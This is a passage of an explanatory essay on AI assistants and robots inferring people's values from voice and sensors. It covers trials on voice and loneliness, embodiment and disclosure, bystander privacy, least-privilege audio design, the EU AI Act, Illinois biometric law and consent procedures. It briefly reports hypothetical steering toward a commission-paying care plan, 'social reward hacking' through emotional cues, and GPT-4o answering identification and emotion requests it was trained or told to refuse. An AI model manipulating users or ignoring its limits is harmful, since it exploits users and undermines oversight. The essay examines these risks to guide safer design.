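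An experiment could directly measure how much knowing a person's values helps an assistant steer them toward a worse choice. Researchers would have an assistant recommend one of two care plans, the worse of which pays the company a commission. The assistant would know what the person values in half of the conversations. If more people chose the worse plan in those conversations, the difference would show the size of the effect. Repeating the experiment with text, a voice and a robot would show whether the effect depends on the assistant's form. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a comparison, so the evidence on voices and bodies comes from studies of loneliness, trust and disclosure.

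### Voices and dependence

The largest of these studies, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is a randomised trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. The researchers assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

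The paper's October 2025 revision reports no significant effects of the three forms. If the groups were about equal in size, each had about 327 people, enough to detect a difference of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. A large average effect of voice over four weeks is therefore unlikely. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because lonely people may chat more.

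Results looked more dramatic in an earlier analysis of the same trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). It adjusted for how long people used the chatbot and found that both voices were associated with less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than text. However, people who used the neutral voice for longer socialised less and had more problematic use than people who used text.

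This adjustment partly undoes the randomisation, because participants decided how long to chat, so the unadjusted comparison is more trustworthy. Suppose a voice has no effect on loneliness but makes long chats easier. In the text group, only very lonely people might chat for 20 minutes a day, while in the voice group moderately lonely people would too. Comparing only the 20-minute users would then make it look as if the voice had reduced loneliness.

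The trial still doesn't rule out harm to some people. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so they could have missed an early change. Nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, and four weeks may be too short for a habit to form. The chatbot also wasn't trying to influence anyone's decisions. The researchers raise that possibility and call it "social reward hacking", which heise online's *OpenAI study* describes as using emotional cues to manipulate people.

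### Bodies, trust and disclosure

People may reveal more about their values to a robot than to a chatbot. In *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025) had 26 students do daily therapy exercises at home for two weeks. Fourteen used a small crocheted robot called Blossom and twelve used a chatbot. GPT-3.5 generated the words for both. Annotators marked replies in which students revealed opinions, judgements or emotions. The share of such replies rose from 27% on the first day to 42% on the last with the robot, but fell from 20% to 12% with the chatbot.

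The students made more remarks to the robot of the kind that, according to the paper, expresses a person's values, though they did not reveal significantly more facts about themselves. A company that wanted to build value profiles would therefore have a reason to prefer robots.

The cause is less clear, because Blossom also spoke aloud and the chatbot apparently did not. The researchers had also visited the homes of students with the robot to help set it up. With so few students, a couple of talkative ones could have made a large difference.

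*Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* (Darwesh, Singh and colleagues, 2025) made a fairer comparison by giving the chatbot a voice too. Sixty people talked with either the chatbot or Pepper, a humanoid robot, about a fictional young woman who needed help with a fundraiser. GPT-4o generated the replies, in an empathetic or a neutral tone. Participants then offered to volunteer an average of 3.7 hours after talking with the robot and 3.8 after talking with the chatbot. Trust did not differ significantly either.

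This is the closest any of these studies came to testing persuasion, and it found no effect, but the test was weak. Even with all 60 people in the analysis, it could reliably have detected only a difference of about two hours or more, and the reported statistics suggest that only 30 people's answers were analyzed. One short conversation also can't show what happens after someone has lived with a robot for a year.

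Giving an agent a virtual body doesn't necessarily make people trust it more. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), people rated their trust in agents with a virtual human body at an average of 7.05 out of 10, and in voice-only agents at 7.5. The paper gives these as simple averages, so the difference may be noise.

*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review of robots that adapt to their users, argues more confidently that a robot's body matters. It cites an earlier review of 65 studies in which physical robots generally made a better impression than virtual agents. It also cites a study in which people trusted a robot more in later sessions, and suggests that this growing trust could lead to "embodied persuasion". But the body may not have caused the increase, since people might also come to trust a smart speaker over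 time. The evidence supports extra care with robots that people live with and confide in, though it doesn't yet show that a body makes people easier to manipulate.

### People who never agreed

Ana's father can at least refuse to use the robot, but his visitors have no account or settings and often don't know what the system infers about them. In the 2026 chat study, P8 discussed her mother's politics and P14 described his roommate's habits. Yun and colleagues point out that Day's users were helping to build profiles of people who had never agreed to take part.

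These profiles are likely to be inaccurate as well as unwelcome. A person who complains about her mother after an argument gives a one-sided account of one bad day, and the mother can't correct the resulting profile because she doesn't know it exists. An assistant can reasonably remember that Ana's mother is coming on Sunday, or even that she doesn't eat meat, because Ana needs this information to cook for her, but it doesn't need to estimate how much her mother values tradition.

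Sensors also record people who aren't the subject of the conversation. A microphone picks up a neighbour through an open window, and a robot films a plumber under the sink. A passer-by may be in view of someone's camera glasses for two seconds. There seem to be no studies of how visitors respond when robots or glasses infer people's values, so safeguards for visitors are based mostly on argument.

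Protecting bystanders can require storing information about them. If a visitor asks a robot never to profile her, the robot has to store her face or voice to recognise her next time. The better default is to register only the user and profile nobody else. The robot then only has to check whether a voice is the user's, and can discard every other voice without identifying it. Speech models have struggled to tell people apart when several talk at once, so the system should infer nothing about anyone at those moments.

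Blurring faces is another option. *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) mentions reports that software blurred faces in images before GPT-4V received them. Blurring protects strangers, but it also prevents a blind person from using the camera to find out whether her friend is smiling.

### Least privilege for sound

Users and bystanders would be safer if the system received less information to begin with. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the access it needs. For example, a program that displays documents shouldn't be able to turn on the microphone.

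For language models that take in sound directly, He et al. apply the principle that a model should receive only the information its task requires. An assistant that only carries out commands can work from a transcript, so it doesn't need the speaker's voice. A pronunciation tutor needs the sounds and intonation, but not the speaker's identity.

Experiments with GPT-4o show why the researchers don't want to rely on instructions alone. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse to identify speakers, but it refused only 1.5% to 16.1% of requests about twelve public figures. The researchers used only clips in which the words didn't give the speaker away. When the model answered, it identified Donald Trump correctly every time and the poet Ocean Vuong 11.5% of the time.

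In another test, GPT-4o had to decide whether to promote a construction worker. All 43 synthetic voices said the same sentence, but the model recommended promotion for 13 of the 20 male voices and 8 of the 23 female ones. Such small numbers are suggestive at best, and some variations of the test showed little or no bias. Giving the model transcripts instead of audio would have prevented any bias based on voice, because the transcripts would all have been identical.

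The third test simulated a law office in which GPT-4o was instructed to refuse any request to identify emotions at work. It refused for only 43.1% of 174 voice clips, but always refused when given only the words. When it did answer, it correctly identified 84.6% of the happy voices and 48.3% of the angry ones. With two options, 48.3% is about what guessing would achieve, and the higher accuracy on happy voices may partly reflect a tendency to answer "happy".

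The objection to least privilege is that it can withhold audio information that keeps people safe. An assistant that receives only a transcript can't detect that the person asking about ladders is seven years old, or that a caller who says she is fine is crying. Even a good list of permitted cues will omit something. Few designers would think to include the beep of a medical monitor, yet it should stop an energy company's assistant from disconnecting the power.

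A language model can use a cue without receiving the recording, which makes the conflict smaller than it looks. A separate, simpler program could detect specific signs in the audio and pass the model a short label.

| Task | What the language model receives | What it doesn't need |
|---|---|---|
| Set a timer | The words | Anything else about the voice |
| Teach pronunciation | The words, speech sounds and intonation | The speaker's identity |
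| Keep visitors out of a profile | Whether the speaker is the registered user | The visitor's identity |
| Answer a question about ladders | The words and "possibly a child" | The speaker's accent, sex or health |

Telling the model that the speaker is a child might even be safer than giving it the sound. In the VoxSafeBench tests, Gemini 3 Pro took a child speaker into account more than twice as often when the prompt stated that the speaker was a child as when the model had to infer this from the voice.

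However, those written labels were always correct. A real detector would mistake some adults for children, and because adults ask most of the questions, they could make up much of the group flagged as children. The system should therefore use the label to answer more cautiously, not to lock the device, and should delete the label after replying.

He and colleagues discuss disguising voices by changing their pitch and resonance. This would make speakers harder to identify, but it could also remove the qualities that make a child sound like a child, so a designer would have to run the child detector before disguising the voice.

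### What European law allows

The EU's AI Act prohibits some inferences from voices and faces, no matter what safeguards a designer adds.

| Provision | What it does | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(f) | Bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education | Systems intended for medical or safety reasons |
| Article 5(1)(g) | Bans sorting individuals by biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets; categorising biometric data in law enforcement |
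| Article 50(1) | Requires providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system | Cases where this is obvious; some systems for dealing with crime |
| Article 50(3) | Requires those who use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation to inform the people exposed to it | Some systems that the law permits for dealing with crime |

Biometric data is personal data that a system obtains by technically processing someone's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as their face, voice or way of walking. It doesn't include the words in a transcript. The Act also distinguishes emotions from their outward signs. A system may register that someone raised their voice, but concluding that they are angry is emotion recognition. The Act doesn't count pain or tiredness as emotions.

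The ban on inferring beliefs doesn't list values, but values and beliefs overlap. One of the three questionnaire items on tradition is about following family or religious customs, and a strong concern for equality may suggest someone's politics. If a system used the pause before Ana's answer about Sunday's service to infer that she is religious, it would probably violate Article 5(1)(g). Inferring this from her words would fall outside the ban, but the result would still count as especially sensitive under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

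Article 50(3) protects bystanders as well as users, since it covers everyone exposed to the system. The European Commission's *Article 50* page summarises the duty, and Pinsent Masons notes that people must be clearly informed no later than their first exposure. William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) Transparency Obligations* gives the example of a game that tracks emotions and displays a notice before play begins, and recommends an especially prominent notice where children are involved. Article 50(3) doesn't require consent, so any right to refuse has to come from other law.

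There is an exception for categorisation that is only a necessary technical part of another service. *AI systems for biometric categorisation and emotion recognition*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes such categorisation as strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. A child detector in a voice assistant might not qualify, because the assistant could work without it.

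The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left these bans in place. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that two new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, but they concern AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, so they don't affect value inference. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the transparency duties have applied since 2 August.

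The Act lists emotion recognition among its high-risk uses, which carry duties such as risk management and human oversight. The main relevant change is that the amendment postponed the duties for this group by 16 months, to December 2027, according to an independent guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In December 2026, a company can therefore sell a home robot that infers emotions without yet meeting these duties, but it must still comply with the bans and the duty to inform.

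The Act excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, but a commercial assistant isn't excluded just because a university studies it. The Act also doesn't place these duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. If Ana's father buys a robot, the Act doesn't require him to warn his guests, but a care company that supplies one may have to.

### Three studies

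Suppose a team wants to infer call-centre workers' values from how they speak to a voice assistant. Inferring a feeling from a sigh, and then a value from that feeling, would break the workplace ban if the Act covered the system. The ban has no exception for consent. The researchers could instead use transcripts and questionnaires, without inferring emotions. They should also keep the results from managers, since a worker may not feel free to refuse a study that her employer supports.

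The next team puts a robot in the father's flat. *The EU AI Act's Transparency Rules*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that emotion recognition is generally legal outside work and education, which would include a home, but people exposed to it must be informed. The flat is also his carer's workplace, so if the robot inferred from her voice that she was irritated while she helped him dress, the ban on emotion recognition at work could apply. The safest design would infer emotions only from the registered user and switch this off whenever anyone else is speaking. The robot could also announce itself at the door, before a visitor comes into view.

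In the last study, Ana wears camera glasses for a month. An inference about a stranger's mood that is legal in a café, with notice, may be illegal in her office or her niece's school. She also can't inform everyone on a busy pavement before the camera records them. The researchers can avoid most of these problems by making no inferences about anyone else's emotions or biometric category, blurring faces on the device and keeping only Ana's speech. They still need a legal basis under the GDPR for the footage. They should also let her take the glasses off without giving a reason, and expect gaps in the data.

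### A different approach in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act regulates the collection of data more than the conclusions people draw from it. According to He and colleagues, it requires informed written consent before anyone collects a voiceprint, and it lets individuals sue for fixed damages. Written consent can make collection legal under this law, but it does not create an exception to the European workplace ban.

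The Illinois law may protect people less when a company only judges them than when it identifies them. A system that guesses a caller's mood but can't recognise her again may not have made a voiceprint. It is also unclear whether the numbers inside a speech model count as a voiceprint.

The law's protection of bystanders has limits too. Meta won *Zellmer v. Meta*, a case about faces in photos that other people had uploaded to Facebook. According to He and colleagues, the court stressed that the law shouldn't impose "extraordinary burdens on businesses", such as getting consent from everyone in every uploaded photo. A company that sells camera glasses would probably make the same argument.

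### Consent to being inferred about

After the 2026 chat study, 14 of the 20 participants said that they hadn't felt uneasy about seeing their conversations analysed, but 17 were concerned about companies creating value profiles. People may accept a recording, or even an inference, and still object to what someone does with it. Yun and colleagues therefore want value inference to be "visible, bounded, and revocable". For the father's robot, the procedure could work like this:

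1. Before the study, the researchers show him an example of an inference, including a wrong one, and ask him to explain in his own words what the robot will do. If he can't, they explain it again or don't enrol him.
2. He decides separately about recording, inferring values, acting on the inferences, sharing them with Ana and using his data to train models. Refusing one doesn't exclude him from the others unless the study can't work without it.
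3. He sets limits. He might rule out religion and health, forbid the microphone in the bathroom and stop the company from using his profile for sales. Each inference has an expiry date, which is a day for "seems frightened" and perhaps six months for "values independence".
4. Once a week, the robot shows him each new conclusion about him and the evidence behind it. It also shows him anything it has stored about other people.
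5. Anyone in the room can stop the recording by saying so or pressing a button. Visitors receive a card that lets them delete a period, such as Tuesday from three to four, so that nobody has to store a face to honour the request.
6. The researchers ask him again after the first week and whenever they add a sensor or a purpose. By then he knows what being observed is like, and he may also have begun to forget about the camera.

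A red light shows when a camera is on, but the system can draw conclusions from a recording weeks later, when the light is off. The father therefore needs a list of those conclusions as well as a sign that the robot is recording.

Withdrawing consent should be as easy as giving it, which the GDPR also requires. When a user withdraws consent, the system should delete the recordings, the measurements it took from them, its inferences about the user and any copies that other programs received. Researchers can test this by asking the robot for help with a shirt before and after the deletion. If the robot still holds back afterwards because the user "values independence", part of the profile has survived.

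Deletion works when the profile is a file the model reads. It is much harder when developers have used the father's data to train the model, because training spreads each example's influence across numbers that also encode everything else the model has learned. According to He and colleagues, techniques for making models "unlearn" often fail to remove the underlying data. Retraining the model without his data would remove its influence, but few companies would do this for one person. So researchers should keep his profile outside the model. If they have to train on his data, they can put what the model learns about him in a small add-on used only for him, which they can delete entirely. The consent form should give the date after which his data enters a shared model, and say plainly that he can stop further use after that date but may not be able to remove what the model has already learned.

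Some effects will remain even after a perfect deletion. If the robot has told Ana that her father seems lonely, they will both still know it after he erases his profile.
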